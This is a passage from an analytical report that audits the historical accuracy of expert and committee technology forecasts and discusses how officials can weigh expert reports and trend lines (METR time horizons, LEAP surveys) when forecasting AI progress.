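Some of the early arrivals are doubtful as well. One forecast was that small tactical nuclear bombs would be available to ground forces in 1984, but the US Army had put such a weapon into service in 1961, three years before the survey. Another was that drugs to control personality would be in wide use. The researchers dated its fulfilment to 1961, when France registered lithium. Each forecast has a signed error of −23 years. Without these two forecasts, the average signed error for the realised forecasts changes from −6.3 to −4.3 years.

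The experts can hardly have been predicting the invention of a weapon that already existed. The graded statements describe what the world would be like in 1984 or 2000, and something can be true of 1984 without having begun that year. For example, the panel said that a universal satellite relay system would improve communication around the world in 1984, and it did. But the forecast counts as a failure because the Intelsat network had reached global coverage in 1969, fifteen years earlier. Nine of the 19 realised forecasts fell outside the window, at least seven of them because the predicted development came too soon.

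Giving the panel credit for all 19 would raise its score to 33%. It would still come last in the table, because treating the other methods the same way would raise their scores to between 50% and 69%. The rule also penalized other forecasters. In 1990 the IPCC forecast a carbon dioxide concentration of 375 to 400 parts per million in 2010. The true figure was 389, but Mullins's researchers marked the forecast wrong because the concentration had first reached 375 in 2003.

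### Is an expert better than a guess?

Mullins wrongly concludes that every method in the audit beat an uninformed guess. The statistical mistake is clearest for the experts, who scored 17% when a guess would have scored 21%.

She tested whether a method had done so badly that a guesser would rarely score as low. The experts had not, since a guesser would have scored that low or lower about 30% of the time. Her result therefore does not show that the experts were worse than guessing, nor does it show that they were better.

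Showing that a method is better than guessing requires the opposite test, which calculates how often a guesser would score at least as well. A guesser would do at least as well as the experts about 80% of the time, so their score is no evidence of skill. With only 58 forecasts, the experts' true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. The two kinds of trend, the models and the scenarios all pass the test easily, if we treat their forecasts as independent.

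The benchmark itself needs care. Mullins supposed that an event was equally likely to come in any of 59 years, so that with a window of 30% of the horizon on each side,

chance of a lucky guess = (1 + 0.6 × horizon in years) / 59

The formula gives 12% for a ten-year forecast, 22% for a twenty-year forecast and 38% for a forecast 36 years ahead. The 21% is an average over all horizons. About a quarter of RAND's forecasts looked 36 years ahead, and if the rest looked twenty years ahead, the fair comparison for the survey is about 26%. A guesser would then do as badly as the panel only about 8% of the time. However, the formula assumes that the event will happen at some point in the 59 years, so it doesn't fit forecasts such as a landing on Mars, for which no year would have been right.

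The same formula also weakens the audit's finding that long-range forecasts were as accurate as shorter ones. Forecasts ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, and those more than twenty years ahead 37%. But the lucky guesser would score 12% on the first group and about 31% on the second, so the forecasters' advantage over guessing fell from 22 percentage points to about six.

### Where the trend lines came from

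The 78 quantitative trend forecasts come from three documents. Forty are United Nations population projections made in 1969, of which 17 succeeded. The other 38 did better, with 21 successes. Population is one of the easiest things to forecast, because most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born, but this does not explain the whole advantage of the trend forecasts.

Most of those successes come from one 1975 NASA document, *Outlook for Space*, which was right in 19 of 28 forecasts. According to Mullins's notes, each forecast had a single author, who worked on the technology. The volume covered information management, where costs and performance had been improving steadily for years. So the best evidence for trend lines comes from individual experts extending curves that were unusually smooth. The third document, on world agriculture, also used quantitative trends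 but was right in only two of ten forecasts, about the same rate as RAND's panel.

The qualitative trends are even less independent of expert opinion. All of them come from another NASA study, *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000*, whose contributors interviewed specialists, extended trends by judgement and sought a consensus without using Delphi. The study's method was as close to an NRC committee's as any in the audit, and its forecasts scored 42%.

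NASA's contributors had an easier task than the RAND panel, so the comparison is not enough to conclude that consensus works better than anonymity. They wrote in the mid-1970s, when the Moon landings were over and nobody expected another soon. Some of their questions were also very easy. One forecast was that American spacecraft would send back more data between 1975 and 2000 than in 1974, whereas the RAND panel had tried to forecast a Moon base.

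### Whether and when

In an earlier audit, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues, including Mullins, tested nine attributes of technology forecasts. Only the method and the horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, while expert opinion produced the largest number of forecasts that eventually came true. The team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

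The 2018 audit does not support this division of labour. There the experts had the lowest share of realised forecasts in the table, at 33%, so they did worst at predicting whether something would happen as well as when.

The two audits also disagree about how accurate long-range forecasts are. Fye and colleagues found that success fell from about 38% for forecasts up to ten years ahead to 14% for longer ones. Mullins's 2018 audit found that long-range technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time under the same window. The choice of documents probably accounts for much of the difference. If Mullins classed all of NASA's forecasts as technology, NASA's two documents supplied 34 of the 47 successes, and the remaining technology forecasts were right only about 20% of the time. One or two documents with unusually good or easy forecasts can therefore change the measured success rate of a whole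 class.

Fye and colleagues also report that forecasts in government documents succeeded about as often as other forecasts, though graders had to interpret them more. Committees did not write many of these documents, so this is only weak evidence that official panels do no worse than other forecasters.

### A famous list from 1967

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000* three years after RAND's survey. The book lists 100 technical innovations they expected by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight reviewers to grade the list and reported in 2002 that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived. The futurist Andy Hines, who had once worked with Albright, was surprised by the low figure and graded the list himself. He found that 49% had clearly happened and another quarter had come close.

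He was surprised because he compared the result with futurists' own records. Hines and his colleagues had rated their own forecasts about 67% accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Forecasters who score their own work know what they meant by a vague sentence, and may remember it in a way that favors them.

Mullins graded 32 dated statements from the same book and found 12 correct, or 38%. That is about twice the score of RAND's panel of experts, but the questions differ too much to show that two named authors, with advice from others, forecast better than a survey. One of the book's statements, for example, was the easy forecast that the world would have fewer than seven billion people in 2000.

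### Military forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest score, an average accuracy of 76% for 81 forecasts about 2020 or thereabouts. The forecasts came from five sources from the 1990s: a magazine article, a think tank's report, a scholar's book, a study by Army officers and a novel by Ralph Peters, a former Army intelligence officer. None of the five was a consensus report by an NRC-style committee.

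The 76% score looks far better than the C that *STAR 21* received, although the Army's committee forecast the same field for the same year. Much of the gap comes from the grading. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in any advanced country had proved a complete prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. The graders of *STAR 21* often wanted to see it in the US Army, and they graded the forecasts twelve years before the target date. The 76% is also an average of scores that could include part marks, such as half a point for a half-true forecast.

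The two large audits treated caveats in opposite ways. When a writer said that a weapon might exist if research went well, Kott and Perconti graded the statement as if it said the weapon would exist, whereas Mullins excluded such statements. Kott and Perconti were the chief scientist and the director of the Army's research laboratory, and their ten graders were senior civilian scientists employed by the Army. They resolved disagreements by favouring the graders who knew the subject best. That is sensible, but it leaves room for judgement by people who depend on long-range forecasts to plan their work.

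In a 1981 Delphi study, experts judged whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years. They were right about 13 of them, but somebody tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about once in twenty attempts. TechCast is a long-running project that collects experts' estimates. Its own organiser reported much smaller errors for forecasts ten years ahead, typically between one year early and three years late.

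### Why information technology scores well

Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others in all three technology audits. Albright's reviewers judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications correct, and fewer than half of those in other fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain why from their data. In the military audit, forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. Kott and Perconti calculate that a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

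Albright suggested that the falling cost and rising power of computers were already visible in 1967, so forecasters had a steady trend to follow. This explanation is plausible and fits the success of NASA's volume on information. A lenient standard may also have helped, because building one working sensor is often easier than building a laser strong enough to shoot down an aircraft.

Kott and Perconti did not count the developments that forecasts missed, which they call a profound limitation of their work. This matters most in computing, where expert panels left out both the web and general-purpose language models.

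### Can a trend line cover a surprise?

One advantage of a trend line over a list of inventions is that the person drawing it need not name what will come next. Someone who extended the rising speed of aircraft in 1937 would have allowed for the jet engine without having heard of it. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, makes this argument for weapons in general. Each technology improves quickly and then levels off, and a new one takes over. In his view, these disruptions keep the long curve steady, because without them it would flatten.

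His main evidence covers seven centuries of weapons that soldiers aim directly at a target, from longbows to tanks. He measured roughly how much energy each could deliver per minute for its weight. The figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that.

The change of pace in the 1830s is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the curve. Over the 185 years from 1830 to 2015, the old rate would have multiplied the figure by

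2^(185/60) ≈ 8.5

and the new rate multiplied it by

2^(185/15) ≈ 5,200

so a careful forecaster in 1830 would have been wrong by a factor of about 600. Kott attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and the political upheavals of the time. He also chose his measure after seeing which weapons succeeded, and he admits that individual weapons scatter widely around the line. The curve smooths over the arrival of the rifle, but it could not have warned anyone about the largest discontinuity in its own history.

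### Experiments with groups

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same questions and randomly assigning how they work together. Mullins cites the forecasting scholar Scott Armstrong, who argued in 2006 that groups that form a judgement together are markedly less accurate than an average of separate opinions. She also cites research from 1983 in which experts adjusted statistical forecasts and made them worse.

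Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering questions with known answers.

Face-to-face meetings did better than Armstrong might have expected in an experiment he published with Andreas Graefe in 2011. They asked 227 people ten factual questions in groups that used one of four methods, including Delphi and ordinary meetings. The methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi was as accurate as meetings on eight questions and more accurate on two, and it was also more accurate than a simple average.

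In another experiment, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at a public event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone answered alone, and then groups of five discussed some of the questions and agreed on a joint answer. The average of as few as four groups' joint answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The need to agree helped in this experiment, probably because the groups talked people out of wild guesses and listened to members who had good reasons.

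Somebody in a group of five may have a fair idea of how tall the Eiffel Tower is, but nobody on a panel in 1964 knew whether people would reach Mars by 2000, so there was no well-informed member for the others to find. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) came closer to real forecasting in a tournament for the American intelligence agencies. They assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in online teams, and the teams forecast world events more accurately. Most of the questions closed within a year, and team members discussed their reasons but still gave individual probabilities. The experiments show that discussion need not make forecasts less accurate, but they did not compare a signed report with a private average for forecasts twenty years ahead.

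### The same question and the same date

Outside the laboratory, a few forecasters have answered the same, or nearly the same, question about the same date. The cases below are the best available for this report, but they are not a random sample.

| Question | Who answered, and how far ahead | Who came closest |
|---|---|---|
| World population in 2000 | RAND's panel, 36 years; Kahn and Wiener, 33; a trend line from 1963, 37 | Kahn and Wiener, with the trend line very close |
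| American mail in 2000 | Office of Technology Assessment and a trend line, both about 19 years | Trend line |
| Intercontinental missiles | Vannevar Bush and von Kármán's group, both in 1945 | Von Kármán's group |
| Electromagnetic guns by 2020 | *STAR 21*, 28 years; Peters, 29; Michael O'Hanlon, 20 | O'Hanlon |
| Battery prices in 2015 | NRC committee and Pike Research, both 5 years | Pike Research |
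| AI at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts and superforecasters, both about 3 years | Experts, though both were far too doubtful |
| Japanese transport technology | The first and second rounds of the same surveys | No clear difference |

The mail, battery, Olympiad and Japanese comparisons each compare forecasts that answer the same question over the same horizon. The missile comparison does too, except that its dates are vague. The population and gun comparisons also keep the question the same, but the horizons differ within each, by a few years for population and by nine for guns. In the large audits, both the question and the horizon vary between the methods being scored.

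The population case shows how a plausible opinion can lose to a simple curve. RAND's panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, 65% more than in 1963. Its members thought that effective birth control would slow the growth, and they were right that birth rates would fall. Extending the growth rate of the early 1960s, about 2% a year, would have given

3.09 billion × 1.02^37 ≈ 6.4 billion

when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Kahn and Wiener also said 6.4 billion. The panel had foreseen the change in direction and overestimated how soon it would matter, much as the Office of Technology Assessment did with electronic mail.

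Individuals do not consistently forecast better than committees. Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, said in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. Von Kármán's group told the Air Forces to expect them, and the Soviet Union flew one twelve years later. O'Hanlon, the scholar among the five military sources, correctly predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on land or in the air by 2020, while Peters wrongly put one on an aircraft in his novel. But O'Hanlon made the same prediction about laser weapons, and by 2018 Chinese companies were advertising truck-mounted lasers for shooting down small drones, which would count as available under Kott and Perconti's rule. An official in 2000 could not have known which of O'Hanlon's two predictions to trust.

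Only the gun and battery cases compare a consensus committee with independent forecasters. In both cases, the committee was less accurate than at least one of those forecasters, but the gun committee was too optimistic and the battery committee too pessimistic.

Averaging does not cure errors that everyone shares. Suppose each expert's date is typically wrong by *s* years, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of an average of *n* experts is then

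s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

Experts in one field read the same papers and watch the same budgets, so their errors are usually related, which limits how much averaging their forecasts helps. If a typical expert is wrong by ten years, averaging sixteen forecasts would cut the error to 2.5 years if the errors were unrelated, but only to about 7.3 years if they had a correlation of 0.5. With the same correlation, the average of a survey of two thousand experts would still be wrong by about 7.1 years, an improvement of about eleven weeks over the committee of sixteen.

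## How much weight to give an expert report on AI

Surveying more experts instead of convening a committee removes little of the error that experts share, so officials have to allow for that error when they read a report on AI. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is a good one to practise on because its writers were careful and open about its limits.

### Findings and forecasts

A reader should first separate what the experts found from what they expect, since both often appear in the same paragraph and in the same tone. The table sorts four statements from Bengio and colleagues.

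| Statement | Type | How a reader can use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks that take people 30 minutes about 80% of the time | Finding | Rely on it up to the date of the evidence |
| If the trend continues, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 | Extrapolation | Check whether the trend has continued |
| Even chance of 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 | Forecast with a probability | Compare it with other forecasts and grade it later |
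| Progress by 2030 could stall, continue or accelerate | List of possibilities | Prepare for each, without knowing which to expect |

Committees do best with statements like the first, because reviewers can check them against published studies. But even a sound finding can go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. At the doubling time of seven months that they cited, AI would have gone from 30-minute tasks to tasks of 3.1 hours (186 minutes) in

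log₂(186 / 30) × 7 ≈ 18 months

or by about the middle of 2027. METR reported 3.1 hours in May 2026, only three months after the report came out. METR had changed its set of tasks in January, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, an official who was planning around 30-minute tasks that summer would have been badly out of date. The date to look for is the evidence cut-off, which may be months earlier than the one on the cover.

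If a report gives a probability, the reader should find out who supplied it. Bengio's team cited a pilot study on the chance that AI progress will soon speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. According to METR (2025), which worked on the pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, there were eight specialists and ten superforecasters. The median of eight ranked answers lies between the fourth and the fifth, so one more participant could have moved it noticeably, and an official should not base a budget on the gap between 20% and 8%.

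It also matters who controls the measure used to score a forecast. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI scored, forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", and it did. Nobody could grade the question on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

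A forecast can be accurate and still miss what matters. The FrontierMath forecast may turn out to be right, but officials could not have foreseen from a score on undergraduate-level problems that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude would prove the Riemann hypothesis that November.

Before opening the report, an official can list the developments that would most change the decision, and then check whether the report covers each one. If one is missing, the remit may explain why. For example, the 2026 edition left out privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, so their absence isn't evidence that the experts thought them unimportant.

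### Comparing the report with a trend

METR's trend in task lengths is the obvious one to compare with a report on AI, and several researchers have tested how reliable it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the slower rate. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

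The period used to measure the doubling time matters more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Going from tasks that take 3.1 hours to tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, requires 5.75 doublings. Starting in May 2026, AI would reach that length in autumn 2029 if the doubling time is seven months and in spring 2028 if it is four.

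Some doublings of AI's time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who extrapolated from the years when AI was making the easier gains could have overestimated progress over the next few years.

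The chart also covers only some kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including designing new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The trend is therefore good evidence about programming and other work that a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement.

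Forecasts based on trend lines can also be too low. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, extrapolated the length of task that AI can do without writing out its reasoning. Its median forecast was that this length might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this OpenAI model had probably reached 15 to 40 minutes before the end of 2026.

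Forecasters with a track record provide another check, but their records on AI are short. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares five expert groups' forecasts of when AI will match people at all kinds of tasks. Every group had brought its estimates forward in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. If a panel and a group of forecasters agree because both have looked at METR's chart, their agreement adds little evidence.

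### When a panel says "unlikely"

Suppose an official gives some AI capability a 40% chance of arriving within five years, and then a panel calls it unlikely. How much the official should change that estimate depends on how often panels make that judgment about events that later happen and how often they make it about events that don't.

Imagine that panels say "unlikely" in 80% of cases where the event fails to come and in 60% of cases where it comes. The official's new estimate should be

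(0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.24 / 0.72 ≈ 33%

If panels call only 20% of the events that later happen "unlikely", the same calculation gives 0.08 / 0.56, or about a 14% chance that an event they call unlikely will happen. The table shows what would happen in 100 such cases, with the event happening in 40 and not in the other 60.

| How often panels say "unlikely" before events that come | "Unlikely", and it comes | "Unlikely", and it does not | Chance after "unlikely" | Chance after any other verdict |
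|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 48 | 33% | 57% |
| 20% | 8 | 48 | 14% | 73% |

In both rows, panels correctly dismiss 48 of the 60 events that never happen, so an official cannot tell which kind of panel they are dealing with from a long list of successful dismissals. The last column also matters, because a panel that seldom misses real events gives a much stronger warning when it does not call an event unlikely.

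The calculation assumes that the official's 40% was not already based on the panel's evidence. If the official and the panel relied on the same chart, the official should adjust that figure less.

No audit yet provides these two rates for AI. Collections of famous blunders cover only events that happened, and most audits start from what experts predicted rather than what they dismissed. The experts' four AI misses in the 2022 tournament help little, because they were closer to one mistake than to four separate ones, and the experts answered as individuals rather than as a committee.

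Twenty cases could be enough. If 20 independent events happened and panels had called 12 of them "unlikely", the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 36% to 81%, which would rule out the better kind of panel. It would be harder to find twenty AI events that do not all depend on the same improvement in language models.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives experts' probabilities for American political events alongside versions corrected for the experts' measured pessimism. No one can yet do the same for AI panels, so an official should try several plausible error rates and see whether the decision changes.

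### Earlier dates or a wider range?

The evidence does not support moving every date in an expert report earlier, even though experts have mostly underestimated what AI can do. Technologies that experts listed have often arrived later than forecast, as with the electromagnetic guns in *STAR 21*, and even in AI the forecasts for driverless cars were too early. Experts also missed some of the largest changes entirely. Moving every date in *STAR 21* five years earlier would have made its forecast for the guns less accurate, and the report would still have omitted the web.

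A uniform correction can fail if the experts were equally wrong in both directions. Suppose a panel forecasts two developments for 2032, and one comes in 2027 and the other in 2037. Moving both forecasts to 2029 reduces one error from five years to two but increases the other from five to eight, so the average error is still five years.

The case for widening the range is better. Based on the figures Murphy and colleagues give for the expert panel LEAP, a reader would have to make a typical member's range about 1.4 times as wide to include the disagreement between members. A range of 2032–2042 would become roughly 2030–2044.

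Widening a panel's range by 40 percent would not have been nearly enough in the worst cases. The Office of Technology Assessment's range for American mail in 2000 was 70 to 110 billion pieces. Widening it that much gives 62 to 118 billion, but the actual figure was 208 billion. A reader should instead find the assumption that all the panel's cases share and vary it. For the mail it was the growth of advertising, and for batteries it was how fast costs would fall. For AI it may be the doubling time, or whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work.

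Adjusting an expert forecast toward faster change is justified where a measured trend supports it. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks lasting eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. When the survey opened, the best AI result was 80% success on tasks lasting 1.5 hours. Even if that length doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours by September 2027. METR reported 3.1 hours during the survey, and starting from that figure brings the date forward to early 2027.

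An official could reasonably move the experts' forecast from 2030 to 2028 or a little earlier. Moving it to early 2027 would rely too heavily on one measurement, especially since METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The same trend is no reason to expect driverless taxis sooner.

### Does agreement add weight?

One view is that an agreed report deserves extra weight because the process filters out weak claims. Bengio calls the 2026 report the most rigorous assessment of its subject available. Outside specialists read early drafts, then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on a full draft. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity,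 and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings. If people with such different interests and opinions let a claim stand, it has had tougher scrutiny than a claim in a blog post.

Bengio and colleagues state that the 2026 report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, and the writers used comments only where they thought it appropriate. The report was therefore not a consensus report in the strict sense, and a reader can't assume that all of its more than one hundred contributors agreed with each claim.

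The opposite view is that consensus reports deserve less weight because they lag behind events and smooth over disagreement. A National Research Council committee gave this some support in 2010. It warned that bringing many perspectives together "could be dangerous" because a consensus tends to replace the variety of views. It also thought that groups of similar people were particularly prone to a lack of imagination.

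Secrecy adds to the lag. In autumn 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports that the speedup might be twofold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A public panel that relies on published work is in a position somewhat like that of a committee studying uranium in 1941. But access to the redacted evidence would not have settled everything, because METR thought much of it was open to several interpretations.

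Expert review is most useful for findings, because a reviewer can point to a study that contradicts a sentence. Reviewers can't check forecasts against outcomes, so the agreed wording may simply be what nobody objected to. An official should therefore place considerable trust in an agreed report's account of what researchers knew at the cut-off date. Its forecasts for specific dates deserve no more weight than those of a good group of independent forecasters, and less if those forecasters have newer evidence.

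### Individual probabilities and dissents

The easiest remedy is for each committee member to write down a probability and a date before drafting starts and again at the end, and for the committee to publish all the answers without names. The members could still sign one text. Readers would see how far the members disagreed and whether drafting had changed anyone's mind, and auditors could eventually calculate the two rates that are missing for AI.

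LEAP has already shown the value of asking the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute compared two sets of answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters about AI's importance by 2040. The experts' average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Because the same people answered both times, the rise reflects changes in their views and not in the panel's membership.

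Probabilities can mislead readers too. LEAP's median expert expects artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work, in 2050. But that date is conditional on its arriving before 2100, to which the same experts gave a median chance of 80%. The chance by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% than 50%, and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that LEAP's organisers also had to correct their account of another question. An outsider could find that mistake because the question was public, but nobody can check the unrecorded guesses behind a committee's "unlikely".

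Minority statements also take little effort to produce, but an official can't assume that a dissent is correct. The doubters in *STAR 21*'s footnotes were right about beaming power to aircraft and wrong about steering missiles through optical fibres. A dissent would be more useful if the dissenting member gave a probability and named the evidence that would change it.

### Frequent updates and continuous forecasting

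More frequent updates would reduce the lag, if the writers can keep to the timetable. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is part of a planned series of regular revisions to AI forecasts, but other work delayed this second-quarter edition, hence the "Q2.5". It changes the forecast dates only slightly and reports greater improvements to the model and evidence behind them. Such an update is still useful because it lets readers distinguish a recently checked forecast from one that nobody has looked at for a year.

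In 2010, a National Research Council committee made a more ambitious proposal, for a permanent system whose staff would keep revising the forecasts. Two American defence offices had asked how to get earlier warning of *disruptive* technologies, meaning those with sudden and unexpected effects. The committee thought that forecasters who rely only on historical data overemphasise gradual change. It also pointed out that a one-off study misses every sign that appears after the experts finish writing.

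People anywhere could suggest technologies, and experts would help refine the suggestions. The National Research Council particularly wanted younger researchers, because forecasters often consult only established experts about things that younger people will invent. The staff would preserve old forecasts so that others could measure their accuracy, and would investigate why they missed a disruption. They would also use *backcasting*: imagining a disruption, working out what would have to happen first, and watching for those signs.

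The committee examined three existing systems, and none met all its requirements. Britain's Delta Scan had not been updated since 2006. TechCast updated its forecasts continuously, but its administrators chose the topics. X2, an American system, had invited 235 experts, who had contributed 262 forecasts by November 2008. The National Research Council found that too few people had rated each forecast to produce meaningful probabilities.

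The proposal's main weakness is its lack of evidence that such a system would forecast more accurately. The committee expected a mixture of experts and the public to do better than experts alone, but none of its three examples came with a record of scored forecasts. The National Research Council also argued that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, even if it is inaccurate. Better decisions are a sensible aim for a government, but they are very hard for an auditor to measure.

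Such a system also needs money and volunteers for many years. *Popular Science* magazine's public prediction market had more than 37,000 users at its peak but lasted less than two years.

Even so, the proposal addresses omissions, which the other remedies mostly don't. LEAP already gives officials regular, dated forecasts on AI, but its organisers choose the questions, so a development they overlook gets no forecast. An open list would help, but it would also attract many bad ideas, and officials would struggle to pick out the good ones.

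Backcasting is more practical and does not require a new institution. An official worried about AI taking over AI research, for example, could ask what would have to happen first. One likely early sign is AI designing tests that METR's staff find useful. The count of such tests in November 2026 was zero, and the official could ask for a new count every few months.
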